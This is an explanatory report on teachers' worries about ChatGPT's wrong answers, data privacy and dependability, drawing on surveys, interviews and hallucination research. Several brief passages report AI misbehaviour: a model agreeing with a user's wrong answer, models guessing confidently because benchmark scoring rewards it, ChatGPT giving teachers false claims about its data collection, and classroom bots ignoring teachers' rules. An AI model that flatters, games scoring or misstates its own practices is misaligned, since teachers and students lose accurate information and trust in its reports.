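# Teachers' concerns about ChatGPT's reliability and security, and how they affect whether it is allowed in class

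## What ChatGPT does in a classroom and who decides whether it is allowed

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types or says. The American company OpenAI released it in November 2022. It is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content on request. Students ask it to explain topics, check homework or write essays. Teachers use it to plan lessons, adapt worksheets and draft letters to parents.

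Teachers raise three practical worries about ChatGPT: it gives wrong answers, it may expose what people type, and it may be down or respond differently on the day a lesson depends on it. Schools have responded with policies ranging from a complete block to compulsory lessons about AI. Whether a worry justifies a policy depends a good deal on how the software works and what kind of access the policy covers.

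### How ChatGPT produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is a very large set of numbers that OpenAI tunes by running enormous amounts of text through it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the tuning with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training the model's completions are close to random. Each pass shifts the numbers slightly towards the words that really came next, and after millions of sentences "right", "around" and "back" come out as likely endings. When someone types a question, the model computes how likely each possible next word is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. (The units are strictly "tokens", which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation.)

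According to OpenAI, the model holds no copies of the sentences it learned from, so it does not answer by looking up passages in a store of checked facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists written outside the company, makes the same point. It adds that the later training stage, in which people's ratings steer the model towards helpful answers, also makes the model tend to agree with the user. A student who asks "My answer is 42, is that right?" may get a yes for that reason alone.

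ChatGPT can now search the web, which has made invented references less of a problem, according to *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me* by RPI Libraries, an American university library. But the library warns that the search engine may be out of date, that some sites block it, and that the summary of a page may be wrong.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

A false statement that a chatbot presents fluently as fact is usually called a hallucination. In *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT's typical errors include fabricated quotes, studies and citations, and that it may sound confident while making them.

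*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of why models hallucinate. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper starts by distinguishing patterns from one-off facts. Spelling follows patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a model trained on enough text rarely misspells. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date appears once or never in the training text, the model can't tell the right day from the other 364. It still produces a date because a date is what belongs next in the sentence.

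They turned this into a theorem by comparing two tasks: producing statements, and sorting a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, into true and false. In the sorting task, a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They proved that the error rate in producing statements is at least twice the error rate in sorting them, minus two correction terms that are small in cases such as birthdays. For isolated facts, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it trained on was true. Models make few errors about the capitals of countries, which appear many times.

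The theorem covers a model fresh from next-word training, and later stages remove many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the survivors largely on how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

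| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The older model scored two points higher on accuracy but produced nearly three times as many falsehoods. Some models already scored close to 100% on SimpleQA in 2025, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes today. They do show why a confident tone is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

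The risk is therefore lower for a question about the water cycle, which appears often in the training text, than for a question about the founder of the local school or a request for page references to a minor novel. The last two are much closer to the birthday case.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Several next words are usually plausible, and the software picks one partly at random. An early difference then changes what follows. Turning off the randomness removes most, but not all, of the variation between answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the rest mainly to server load. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chips add rounded numbers. The resulting tiny rounding differences occasionally change which word is chosen.

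The newsletter The Signal reports the result of the company's test, which used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and not ChatGPT. The researchers turned randomness off, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

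Two different answers can both be true, so variation is not always error. It is a bigger concern when the model has little information about the subject. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different titles, all wrong. A teacher who tries a question the evening before class sees one answer, and thirty students who type it the next morning may each get a different one.

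### The three concerns, and two that compete with them

Accuracy is how often the chatbot's answers are correct. Suppose a student asks for a worked solution to a quadratic equation and ChatGPT drops a minus sign in the third line. The rest of the working still looks as tidy as a correct solution, and to catch the error the student would need the skill the lesson is meant to teach.

Data security means protecting what students and teachers enter from leaks, theft and unauthorised access. If a teacher pastes a student's special-education record into ChatGPT to get help with a letter home, the record goes to a company's servers, where a break-in or a software fault could expose it. Data privacy concerns who may collect, keep, use and share the record, even when nothing leaks. A company with strong security could still reuse the text if its contract allows it.

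Dependability is whether the service is available when needed and behaves the same way from one lesson to the next. If the service goes down during a task built around the chatbot, the lesson stops. A model update that changes how a tested prompt works is also a dependability problem. "Reliability" covers both accuracy and dependability, so a teacher who calls ChatGPT unreliable may mean either.

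Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026 for individual users outside Europe, the company does not warrant that its services will be "uninterrupted, accurate or error free", or that content will be secure. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI commits to reasonable skill and care but does not promise to keep the service in its current form for any particular period. Such disclaimers are common in consumer software and do not show how often things go wrong, but they leave most of the risk with the user when a teacher builds a lesson on a consumer account.

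Besides these three concerns, teachers worry that students will cheat and stop thinking for themselves. A more accurate and dependable chatbot would not resolve either worry and, if anything, would be more tempting to copy from.

### Whose account it is, and who does the typing

People who disagree about "ChatGPT in class" often have different products in mind. Personal accounts fall under OpenAI's consumer terms, which require users to be at least 13, or older if their country sets a higher age for consenting to use the service. Anyone under 18 needs a parent's or guardian's permission. OpenAI may train its models on what users type unless they opt out. The terms also forbid using output about a person to make decisions that have a legal or material effect on them, including educational decisions. On a plain reading, that stops a teacher from letting ChatGPT determine a student's grade or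 placement.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved personal-account users into a teen version of ChatGPT if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version has stricter content limits and can steer a student who asks for a quick answer towards step-by-step help. OpenAI designed it for learning outside the classroom. For classes of children under 13, OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* says that an adult must conduct the interaction.

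School-managed accounts operate under a contract between OpenAI and a school, district or university. OpenAI has offered ChatGPT Edu to educational institutions since 2024 and ChatGPT for Teachers to American school staff since 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers* describes the teacher version as free for verified educators through June 2028 and not open to students. By default, OpenAI does not train on what staff enter, and administrators can control who joins and what each role may do. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026) reports that the teacher version reaches more than 300,000 staff in 30 states.

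The line between personal and school-managed accounts is not always clear. A teacher can open a ChatGPT for Teachers workspace alone by proving employment and ticking a box to accept a student data privacy agreement. The district can later claim its email domain and direct those teachers into its own workspace. If someone opens a personal account with a school email address, OpenAI may, after notice, add it to the school's account, and the school's administrator can then see its contents.

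Classroom AI tools such as Brisk Teaching and Playlab run on general models, sometimes OpenAI's, and add limits, teacher controls and their own terms. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* makes the developer responsible for obeying child-privacy law. It also bars the developer from processing the personal data of children under 13 unless the developer first sets up the service so that OpenAI retains none of that data. A district can therefore reject ChatGPT and approve a tool that runs on much the same model. Its reasons would probably have more to do with contracts and controls than with wrong answers.

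The other distinction is who types. In student-facing use, students enter the requests; in teacher-facing use, the teacher does, to prepare lessons or handle paperwork. The AI task force report of the American teachers' union NEA (2024) adds institution-focused systems, which handle tasks such as timetabling or flagging students at risk. The three concerns matter more or less depending on who types. A teacher who asks for ten practice questions can check them before anyone else sees them, and loses an hour if there is an outage on Sunday evening. A student working alone often cannot check the answers, and an outage during Monday's class means everyone loses the lesson. Limiting use to teachers does not remove the data security risk, however, because teachers hold the sensitive records.

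### Who decides, and what they can choose

In the United States, the district that runs the local public schools typically controls the network, signs the contracts and keeps a list of tools it has reviewed and approved. A school may add its own rules on homework or phones. Teachers decide what happens in their own lessons, but they can usually choose only from the products that others have allowed. A teacher can decline to use ChatGPT where the district permits it, but cannot easily use it with students where the district blocks it.

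Districts answer to the state or, in countries with centralised schooling, to the education ministry. By July 2024, NEA counted 16 states with official or other guidance on AI. Tennessee had also required its districts to write policies, and some districts elsewhere had banned AI outright and then lifted the ban. States can also shape the terms on which districts buy. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a privacy agreement spanning 16 states that lets districts adopt ChatGPT for Teachers without negotiating their own. Parents also have a say, because OpenAI requires their permission for anyone under 18.

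The decisions themselves fall along a range:

- Block. The system bars ChatGPT from its devices and network, though not from students' own phones. A ban for a fixed period, with a review at the end, is a moratorium.
- Teacher use only. Staff may plan and administer with it; students may not type to it.
- Approved tools only. Anything off the list is out, which may exclude ChatGPT and admit a classroom AI tool.
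- Allow with conditions, such as a minimum age, a parent's signature, supervision, or a rule that students declare what they used.
- Require. The system makes use of AI, or lessons about it, compulsory.

One school system can take several of these positions at once. In 2026–27, New York City Public Schools has a moratorium on student-facing use up to grade 8 and requires AI lessons in high school.

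Four laws recur in these decisions. The US federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives families the right to see and protect their child's education records. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), also federal, protects personal information that online services collect from children under 13. New York's Education Law 2-d limits how anyone may share or use student data. It requires New York City Public Schools to have every vendor sign an agreement on handling student information and meet recognised security standards. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to have a legal ground for handling personal data, gives people rights over that data, and lets each member state set the age, between 13 and 16, at which a child can consent to online services.

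All four laws are about data, and none sets a standard for how often a chatbot's answers to schoolwork must be right. A district's lawyers can therefore stop a product over its privacy terms, but educators have to judge its accuracy.

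## What surveys of teachers find

Across surveys, teachers generally worry most about cheating and students who stop thinking for themselves. Wrong answers rank close behind in surveys that list them. Between a third and a little over half of teachers worry about student data, depending on the question, and almost no surveys include questions about dependability.

Most pollsters ask about "AI", and the teachers who answer may have something other than ChatGPT in mind. In *What's Holding Educators Back From Adopting AI?*, an article in the American trade newspaper Education Week, Prothero (2026) quotes the learning coach Melissa Weatherwax, who said that teachers often use AI tools made for schools, while students can use anything they like once they leave the classroom. Teachers' answers about "AI" may therefore combine their opinions of a classroom tool they know well and a chatbot they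 mostly see through their students' homework.

### The NPR/Ipsos poll of spring 2026

The American broadcaster NPR and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 545 teachers, from preschool to the end of high school, between 27 April and 5 May 2026. Ipsos used a panel that it recruits by random sampling, so the results should hold for American teachers in general, within the margin of error.

In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 55% of teachers said the statement that AI is mostly a shortcut for avoiding work described their view very or extremely well, and 54% said the same of the statement that AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking. Majorities also agreed that AI hurts students' ability to form real-life relationships (65%), erodes trust between students and teachers (59%) and makes it harder to judge what students know (57%).

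None of the fixed questions covered wrong answers, student data or outages. The word "reliable" was used only about AI detection software, which guesses whether a machine wrote a text. Among teachers, 36% found this software reliable, 21% did not and 42% had never used it. These figures don't measure how much teachers trust ChatGPT.

Ipsos also asked teachers to describe in their own words their "single biggest concern" about AI in schools. The answers could have shown how many teachers raise errors or privacy unprompted, but the published results don't include a tally, only a note that Ipsos provides the answers separately.

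*Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), an NPR story republished by the local station Michigan Public, includes interviews with two teachers who expect AI to make mistakes. Joann Purcell, a maths teacher, says AI isn't reliable enough to write maths questions, and that if she has to hunt for the mistakes, she might as well write the questions herself. She doesn't use AI with her students. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California, has her students ask ChatGPT to describe an animal and then check the description against reliable sources.

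### How precise such a percentage is

Ipsos publishes a margin of error of 5.0 percentage points for its survey of 545 teachers. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin at 95% confidence would be at most 4.2 points (1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 545)). Ipsos's margin is larger because it weights the answers so that the sample matches the country on age, sex, region, income and a few other traits, which reduces precision. Ipsos reports a design effect, the statistical measure of this loss, of 1.40. Its 545 interviews therefore carry about as much information as 389 from a simple random sample (545 ÷ 1.40). The margin grows by the square root of the design effect, about 1.18, which raises it from 4.2 to 5.0 points.

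Ipsos put some questions only to the 339 teachers who had used AI in their work. If the same design effect applies to them, the calculation runs:

- 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 339) = 5.3 points
- 5.3 × √1.40 = 6.3 points

Of these teachers, 69% say AI has made them more productive, though the true share is probably between about 63% and 75%. The one-point gap between "shortcut" and "critical thinking" is far too small to rank those two worries.

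The margin of error covers only chance in who gets sampled, not the effect of a badly worded question, which can be several times larger.

### Teachers outside the United States

The largest international source is the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, last ran in 2024. The figures here cover lower secondary teachers, whose students are mostly in their early teens. The OECD's definition of AI includes speech recognition, learning analytics and robots as well as ChatGPT. Teachers based their answers on the models available in 2024, so the results are best read as a baseline for later surveys.

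Around seven in ten of the teachers surveyed agreed that AI lets students pass off others' work as their own. Around four in ten agreed that it may compromise data privacy and security, and a similar share agreed that it may amplify biases and reinforce students' misconceptions.

Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the world federation of teachers' unions, reports that 66% of teachers in TALIS agreed that AI makes recommendations that may not be appropriate or correct. The summary also reports that 41% of teachers use AI, while the OECD's own average is 36%, a figure Euronews (2025) also gives for 27 OECD countries. The federation may have averaged over a different group of countries. Its other figures closely match the OECD's, so 66% is unlikely to be far off.

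A teacher among the 66% could have agreed with the statement because they found AI's lesson ideas too childish for their class, without having seen any factual errors. Agreeing that a recommendation "may" be wrong also means only accepting that possibility, which is weaker than being worried about it.

Teachers' views on AI's reliability vary by country and by the age of their students. *Teachers turn to AI, but doubts linger*, in The Educator, reports that more than four in five lower secondary teachers in Australia were concerned about inappropriate or incorrect recommendations. Primary teachers were less likely than lower secondary teachers to report the problem in 10 of the 15 school systems with data on both. Upper secondary teachers were more likely than lower secondary teachers to report it in four of eight systems. Perhaps older students' work gives a chatbot more chances to make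 mistakes, though primary teachers also use AI less and so have seen less of what it produces.

### American surveys that asked about errors and data

*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) provides the most useful American figures. The report comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for digital civil rights. CDT ran an online survey of 806 teachers of grades 6 to 12 between June and August 2025, using quotas and weights to match the national teaching force.

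The researchers gave teachers a list of possible problems and asked which ones worried them. Of the teachers, 59% worried about inaccurate or incomplete information from AI tools, 54% about companies' access to the data that classroom AI tools collect on students, and 51% about the use in class of AI tools not designed for education. The last item is the closest to a question about ChatGPT itself. Parents worried more than teachers about all three.

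Two familiar worries ranked higher. About 71% of teachers feared that AI weakens skills such as writing, reading comprehension and critical thinking, and 66% worried about telling whether students had done their own work.

CDT also found that about 23% of teachers reported at least one of three problems in the 2024–25 school year: an AI system in a class failed to work as described, it treated students unfairly, or its use damaged the community's trust in the school. No more than 13% reported any single problem. Teachers who used AI in many ways were more likely to report at least one problem (38%) than those who used it in few ways or none (10%). Heavy users have more opportunities to see a tool fail, so the gap does not prove that they chose worse tools.

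The same share, 23%, said their school had a large-scale breach of student data that year. Heavy users again reported this more often (28% against 18%). But the question covered any breach at the school, so the figures don't show that AI tools leaked anything.

*Do AI Guardrails Go Far Enough for Students?*, a report on a survey for Arkansas State University, gives the highest figures for accuracy problems. The survey covered 760 school educators from an online participant pool. The university gives no date for it and describes it as nonscientific and not meant to represent all teachers. Asked about students using AI without safeguards, 76% named exposure to misinformation and 79% named digital dependency. In addition, 72% had stepped in after a student received an inaccurate answer. They most often reported confused or frustrated students (44%), trouble managing the class (37%) and extra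 work for themselves (36%).

In the Arkansas State survey, 44% of educators blamed "AI malfunctions or misleading outputs" for harm to learning. This is the survey's closest measure of reliability, but it is hard to interpret because it covers both technical failures, such as a chatbot crashing, and factual errors, such as a wrong date for the French Revolution.

Two further studies, neither nationally representative, also found that teachers worried most about cheating or lost thinking. *How are Illinois Teachers Using AI?*, by Rakisheva, Lindgren and Verschueren, reports an unweighted survey of nearly 900 Illinois teachers in late 2025. Among those who used AI, generative tools such as ChatGPT were the most common, so the survey is one of the better guides to opinion about chatbots. Ninety percent of teachers were concerned that AI may reduce critical thinking, and more than half worried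 about data privacy and student surveillance. Teachers also worried about incorrect recommendations.

DeJager (2026), in *Teachers worried about students cheating with AI*, surveyed 303 school staff in Wisconsin and 132 elsewhere in the country between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Cheating and plagiarism were the most common concerns, at 65% in Wisconsin and 74% elsewhere. DeJager says a large number were also concerned about misinformation and data privacy, but gives no percentages for either.

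In *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, a study from RAND, an American research institute, Kaufman, Woo and colleagues asked 3,631 principals in spring 2024 what influenced their own use of AI at work. Data privacy was an influence for 70% of them, and a lack of training for 72%.

In the table, a dash means that the publisher reports no figure or did not ask.

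| Survey | Who and when | Accuracy | Data security or privacy | Dependability | Cheating or lost thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, for NPR | 545 US teachers, April–May 2026 | – | – | – | 55% mostly a shortcut; 54% harder to learn critical thinking |
| OECD, TALIS | Lower secondary teachers, many countries, 2024 | 66% agree advice may be inappropriate or incorrect (from Education International) | About 40% agree AI may compromise it | – | About 70% agree students can misrepresent work |
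| Laird and colleagues | 806 US teachers, grades 6–12, June–August 2025 | 59% worry | 54% worry about companies' access; 35% about what the school collects and stores | 23% saw at least one of three problems, including a tool that failed to work as described | 71% worry about weaker skills |
| Arkansas State University | 760 US educators, undated, not representative | 76% name misinformation | – | 44% report harm from "malfunctions or misleading outputs" | 79% name digital dependency |
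| Rakisheva and colleagues | Nearly 900 Illinois teachers, late 2025, unweighted | Named as a fear | More than half | – | 90% fear less critical thinking |
| DeJager | 435 US school staff, 2025–26, not representative | Named, no figure | Named, no figure | – | 65% in Wisconsin and 74% elsewhere name cheating |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 3,631 US principals, spring 2024 | Not listed; some wrote it in | 70% say it influences their own use | – | – |

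The dependability column is nearly empty because pollsters rarely ask about it, so the gaps aren't evidence that teachers don't care. None of these surveys includes a figure for how many teachers worry that ChatGPT will be down during a lesson or respond differently after an update.

College teachers seem to share the concern about accuracy. In a poll by Instructure, which sells software to colleges, two-thirds of college instructors and students said they were concerned about it (Spitalniak, 2026, *90% of students use AI in the classroom, Instructure poll finds*). Elon University (2026) found that 69% of American college faculty now teach topics such as hallucinations, bias and privacy in their courses.

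The worries also seem to last. Michigan Virtual's *AI in Education* (2026), the third yearly survey of the state's educators, found that many themes about barriers and trust had stayed much the same since 2024, although the software had changed a great deal.

### Why the shares change with the question

On CDT's list, teachers only have to recognise a worry such as "AI tools giving inaccurate information", and they can tick as many items as they like. The Ipsos question is open and asks for "your single biggest concern", so teachers have to think of a worry themselves and name only one. A teacher who worries a lot about cheating and a fair amount about errors would count towards accuracy on CDT's list but only towards cheating in the Ipsos question. Accuracy could therefore score 59% on the list and a small fraction of that in the open answers, even if teachers held the same views in both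 surveys.

RAND's survey of principals listed seven possible concerns about AI, including data privacy but not accuracy. Principals could also add their own, and 16% did. The quality of AI's output was among the most common additions, along with ethical questions such as whether using AI amounts to plagiarism. Fewer than 16% of principals therefore raised accuracy, compared with 70% for privacy. This gap is not a reliable measure of how much more they care about privacy, because only privacy was on the list.

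In a RAND survey, Kaufman and colleagues asked teachers who planned lessons with AI to describe how they used it, and analysed 1,861 answers. Only 40 teachers, about 2%, mentioned drawbacks, mostly that they had to check the output for errors. In the Arkansas State survey, 72% had intervened over an inaccurate answer. The two groups differ, but most of the gap must come from the questions, because teachers asked how they use AI have little reason to list its faults.

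CDT's survey asked the same 806 teachers two questions about data, so differences between samples can't explain the gap in their answers. Of these teachers, 54% worried about companies' access to data from classroom AI tools, while 35% worried about the privacy and security of data that their own school collects and stores. Teachers apparently trust their school more than its suppliers. Depending on the question cited, the survey supports both the claim that "a third of teachers worry about student data" and the claim that "most teachers" do.

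Figures on guidance also depend on the answer categories. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 public-school teachers in February and March 2026. Gallup asked about ten tasks for which teachers might use AI and found that 34% of teachers had received no guidance on any of them, 48% only informal guidance and 18% some formal guidance. A few weeks later, Ipsos put 52% in a single category of teachers whose school had offered no guidance or who weren't sure what it was. A teacher who had picked up a few hints from her principal could easily count as informally guided in Gallup's survey and as "not sure" in Ipsos's.

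### Why some teachers don't use AI

"Why do you not use it?" is a different kind of question again. Only non-users answer it, and it asks for a cause. In TALIS, teachers who had not used AI in the previous 12 months gave these reasons:

- 75% lacked the knowledge and skills to teach with it.
- 48% believed that teachers should not use AI in teaching.
- 37% said their school lacked the infrastructure.
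- 33% felt overwhelmed by new technology.
- 12% said their school did not allow it.

The shares for skills, infrastructure and feeling overwhelmed come from the OECD. The exact figures for the other two reasons come from Education International and agree with the OECD's rounded ones. The reasons don't include wrong answers or data protection, but these concerns may still matter, since a teacher who distrusts chatbots' facts could well say that AI has no place in teaching.

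The 12% who cited a ban are a share of the teachers who had not used AI, not of all teachers. About 64% had not used it, so roughly 8% of all teachers gave a ban as a reason for not using it. That figure may leave out teachers who work under a ban but never wanted to use AI, or who use it regardless.

Of the reasons teachers gave for not using AI, only a lack of infrastructure relates to dependability, and it concerns the school's equipment rather than ChatGPT. The share of non-users who cite it varies widely by country. In Japan, where only 17% of teachers had used AI, 65% of non-users said their school lacked the infrastructure and 88% said they lacked the skills, according to the OECD.

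The order of reasons for not using AI was different in Illinois. Rakisheva and colleagues found that 32% of teachers there had never used AI in the classroom. The most common reason, at 44%, was the belief that AI should not be used in education. Fewer cited a lack of skills, and only a small portion said their school did not allow AI. The survey covered only one state, and its sample may lean towards people with strong views. But by late 2025 teachers had had three years to try ChatGPT, so more of the remaining non-users may have decided against it.

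Fortune reported that in a 2023 survey by Imagine Learning, a company that sells digital lessons, about a fourth of educators who did not use AI in class gave data privacy and ethical concerns among their reasons. Even allowing for the survey's age, that is well below the shares of teachers who select data privacy from a list of worries, and teachers can worry about privacy without avoiding AI because of it.

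### Whether schools stand in the way

In the Ipsos poll, 7% of American teachers said their school discouraged teachers from using AI in the classroom, 39% said it encouraged them, and 52% said there was no guidance or they were not sure. Schools supplied AI software for teachers (44%) about twice as often as for students (21%), and 56% of teachers said their students did not use AI in class on any day of the week.

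Fewer schools have formal rules on AI than have AI software. A third of teachers in the Ipsos poll said their school had a formal policy on student use, and 23% said it had one on teacher use. In DeJager's survey, 33% of respondents in Wisconsin and 29% elsewhere reported a formal district policy. Prothero cites an October 2025 Education Week survey in which only 13% of educators said their district had an AI policy and had made it clear to both staff and students. In that survey, 44% had received no training on AI, which fits the large share of TALIS non-users who said they lacked the skills.

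Where a school has no rule, the decision falls to the individual teacher, and teachers have become more opposed to AI in class. EdChoice, an American group that campaigns for school choice, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,030 teachers from 1 to 9 April 2026 (*Spring Teacher Survey*, 2026). Its *Surveying Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 55% opposed using AI in the classroom and 38% supported it, and that support had fallen eight points since the previous autumn. It also reports that 65% opposed letting students use AI for schoolwork, up from 57%.

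EdChoice's analyst suggests worry about learning as one possible reason for the drop in support, and 42% of the teachers were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on their students' learning that year. But finding both in the same survey doesn't show that one caused the other, and doubts about accuracy or privacy could also have contributed. High school teachers, whose students have the most essays that a chatbot could write, are the most negative. In Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026), 47% of them call AI's effect on education negative, compared with 32% of elementary teachers.

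Some 78% of the teachers in the Ipsos poll agreed that schools should teach responsible use of AI. If both samples represent the same profession, at least four in ten teachers would keep AI out of students' schoolwork but still want lessons about it.

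## How concerns turn into decisions: interviews and statistical models

Teachers can worry about wrong answers and still use ChatGPT every day. Surveys measure how many teachers worry and how many use AI, but they seldom show what worried teachers do next. Interviewers can ask teachers what they did after catching an error, and statistical models can test whether teachers who worry more also plan to use AI less. Both kinds of evidence are limited. *How Math Teachers Are Making Decisions About Using AI*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that little research explains how educators make these decisions.

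### The interview studies

For *More than Model Documentation* (2023), Tan and Subramonyam interviewed 22 American middle and high school teachers of writing-heavy subjects, such as English and history, for 90 to 120 minutes each during ChatGPT's first year. The teachers read OpenAI's technical description of GPT-3, an earlier model in the same family, then tried ChatGPT while sharing their screens and thinking aloud. The first 14 explored freely, as if preparing advice for a district that was writing a policy. Many got stuck, so the researchers had the last eight test a specific classroom task instead. Schools can now get accounts and guidance that didn't exist then, so the study is useful mainly as a record of what teachers wanted to know.

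In *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers from one large American school district for about an hour each in spring 2025. The district had encouraged staff to try generative AI and subscribed to MagicSchool AI, a classroom AI tool for teachers, but it had no formal policy on AI in class. ChatGPT was still the most common tool, listed by 18 of the 22 teachers.

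Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) study chatbots meant for students in *Will It Teach as Intended?*. In workshops in summer 2026, 27 middle school teachers from two American states built chatbots on a web platform. A teacher writes the bot's purpose and rules, then picks the model that runs it, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The teachers had about an hour to build and test their bots, then took part in a group interview. The researchers also kept the logs.

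For *Exploring the factors affecting the adoption AI techniques in higher education*, Al-Mughairi and Bhaskar interviewed 34 teachers at ten branches of a public university in Oman, also in ChatGPT's first year. Another 42 had volunteered, but the researchers stopped when interviews no longer brought up anything new. Because these teachers work at a university, the special rules on children's data don't apply to most of their students.

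Teachers who avoid ChatGPT altogether probably seldom volunteer for interviews about it. The Oman team accepted only teachers who knew or used ChatGPT, and Dangol and colleagues recruited through the district's director of educational technology. The interviews are good evidence of what individual teachers mean and do, but not of how common those views and practices are.

### What teachers mean by "unreliable" and "unsafe"

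Teachers' most basic concern about reliability is that ChatGPT gets facts wrong. A social studies teacher told Dangol and colleagues that it gives lots of wrong dates. Teachers in the 2023 interviews found that it invented citations and wrongly summarized lesser-known books. Some had also assumed that ChatGPT looked things up on Google, which it could not do by itself at the time, and they trusted its answers too much.

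A correct answer can also be useless for the lesson. One teacher asked ChatGPT to simplify instructions for students who were learning English, and it removed words such as "theme" that the lesson was meant to teach.

Teachers also have concerns about dependability, because the software doesn't always behave the same way twice. Several of the teachers Tan and Subramonyam interviewed lost some confidence in ChatGPT after finding that it would no longer grade student work. A teacher in the 2026 workshops told her bot not to give away answers, and one model followed the instruction while another didn't. Inconsistency is an especially sensitive issue in grading. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study of AI tools that researchers designed with secondary teachers, found that a drifting scoring scale or a deduction for something outside the marking criteria could quickly erode trust, even among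 teachers who were open to AI. Few of these complaints concern outages, though some workshop teachers mentioned poor internet connections, a shortage of devices, and school networks that blocked parts of the platform.

Teachers' safety concerns went beyond data leaks. In 2023, teachers wanted to know what happened to student data, whether OpenAI would train on it, whether students still owned their work and whether these practices complied with FERPA. Some asked ChatGPT itself and got false information about its data collection. One teacher in Oman feared that companies might use stored personal data for advertising.

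Teachers also asked about students' safety. One American teacher pointed out that examiners who mark Advanced Placement essays have a procedure for alerting the school when a student writes something alarming, and asked what the equivalent would be if a student wrote about self-harm in ChatGPT. In such cases, protecting students' data can conflict with letting adults read their conversations.

Some teachers also wanted to protect themselves. A special education teacher told Dangol and colleagues that she used her school account so that the district could inspect everything she did. This is close to the opposite of what a parent or lawyer would usually mean by privacy.

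### What they do about it

Teachers usually deal with ChatGPT's factual errors by checking everything it writes. One literacy teacher said she does an "almost a hundred percent fact check" before she posts anything. In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026), teachers who had tried a tool for drafting marking criteria were more willing to adopt it if they could revise the draft and keep control of what they assessed. But checking takes time and discipline. An Omani teacher admitted to sometimes skipping it and assuming the answer was right. Tan and Subramonyam watched many teachers let factual errors "slide" because they could fix the text later, and then call ChatGPT useful after a single success. Relying on later corrections does limited harm in lesson planning, but it doesn't protect students who use ChatGPT alone.

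Teachers commonly protect student data by keeping it out of the chatbot. A middle school science and social studies teacher sometimes pastes student work into an AI tool for help with grading. He copies only the text of the assignment, without the name, personal details or drawings, so he can't simply scan and upload the page. Sometimes he finds it easier to grade the work himself. His privacy concern therefore reduces his use of AI only for grading, and he still uses it for planning. Another teacher in the district enters the test scores of students with special needs into Google's Gemini without names. This protects students less than it appears to, since a set of scores and a disability might identify a child in a small school.

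Teachers who build their own chatbots can limit what the bots answer. In the study by Riahi and colleagues, 14 of the 27 teachers wrote such limits into the bots' rules, such as not answering off-topic questions or not giving direct answers. One group's water cycle bot answered a question about the water cycle and declined an off-topic one, as intended.

The researchers checked how often such instructions held. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, score the bots' replies from 1 to 4, after comparing its scores with their own on a fifth of the records and refining the scoring prompts until the two agreed exactly 83% of the time. A bot passed with a score of 3 or 4:

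| What the researchers checked | Bots that passed, out of 27 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reply answers the message | 24 | 88.9% |
| The reply fits the persona and tone | 22 | 81.5% |
| The reply follows the teacher's rules | 19 | 70.4% |
| The reply serves the teacher's stated purpose | 16 | 59.3% |

The 70.4% figure is generous, because a bot could pass on rules by following only most of them. The teachers were also testing their own bots, and a class of 13-year-olds would probably push harder. But the sample is so small that each bot counts for almost four percentage points, and most of these teachers were writing such instructions with this tool for the first time. Better-tested instructions might hold up better. For now, teachers take a real risk if they restrict a chatbot and assume the limits will hold.

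Some teachers leave the decision to their district. A science teacher said she had hesitated to use generative AI until her district promoted it, and then kept using it because she "won't get in trouble". She also wanted a list of approved tools for classroom use. The approval process can also stop a keen teacher for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's answers. In the 2026 workshops, one teacher described a "very intense approval process" for new tools, and another said that the district adds further checks on privacy.

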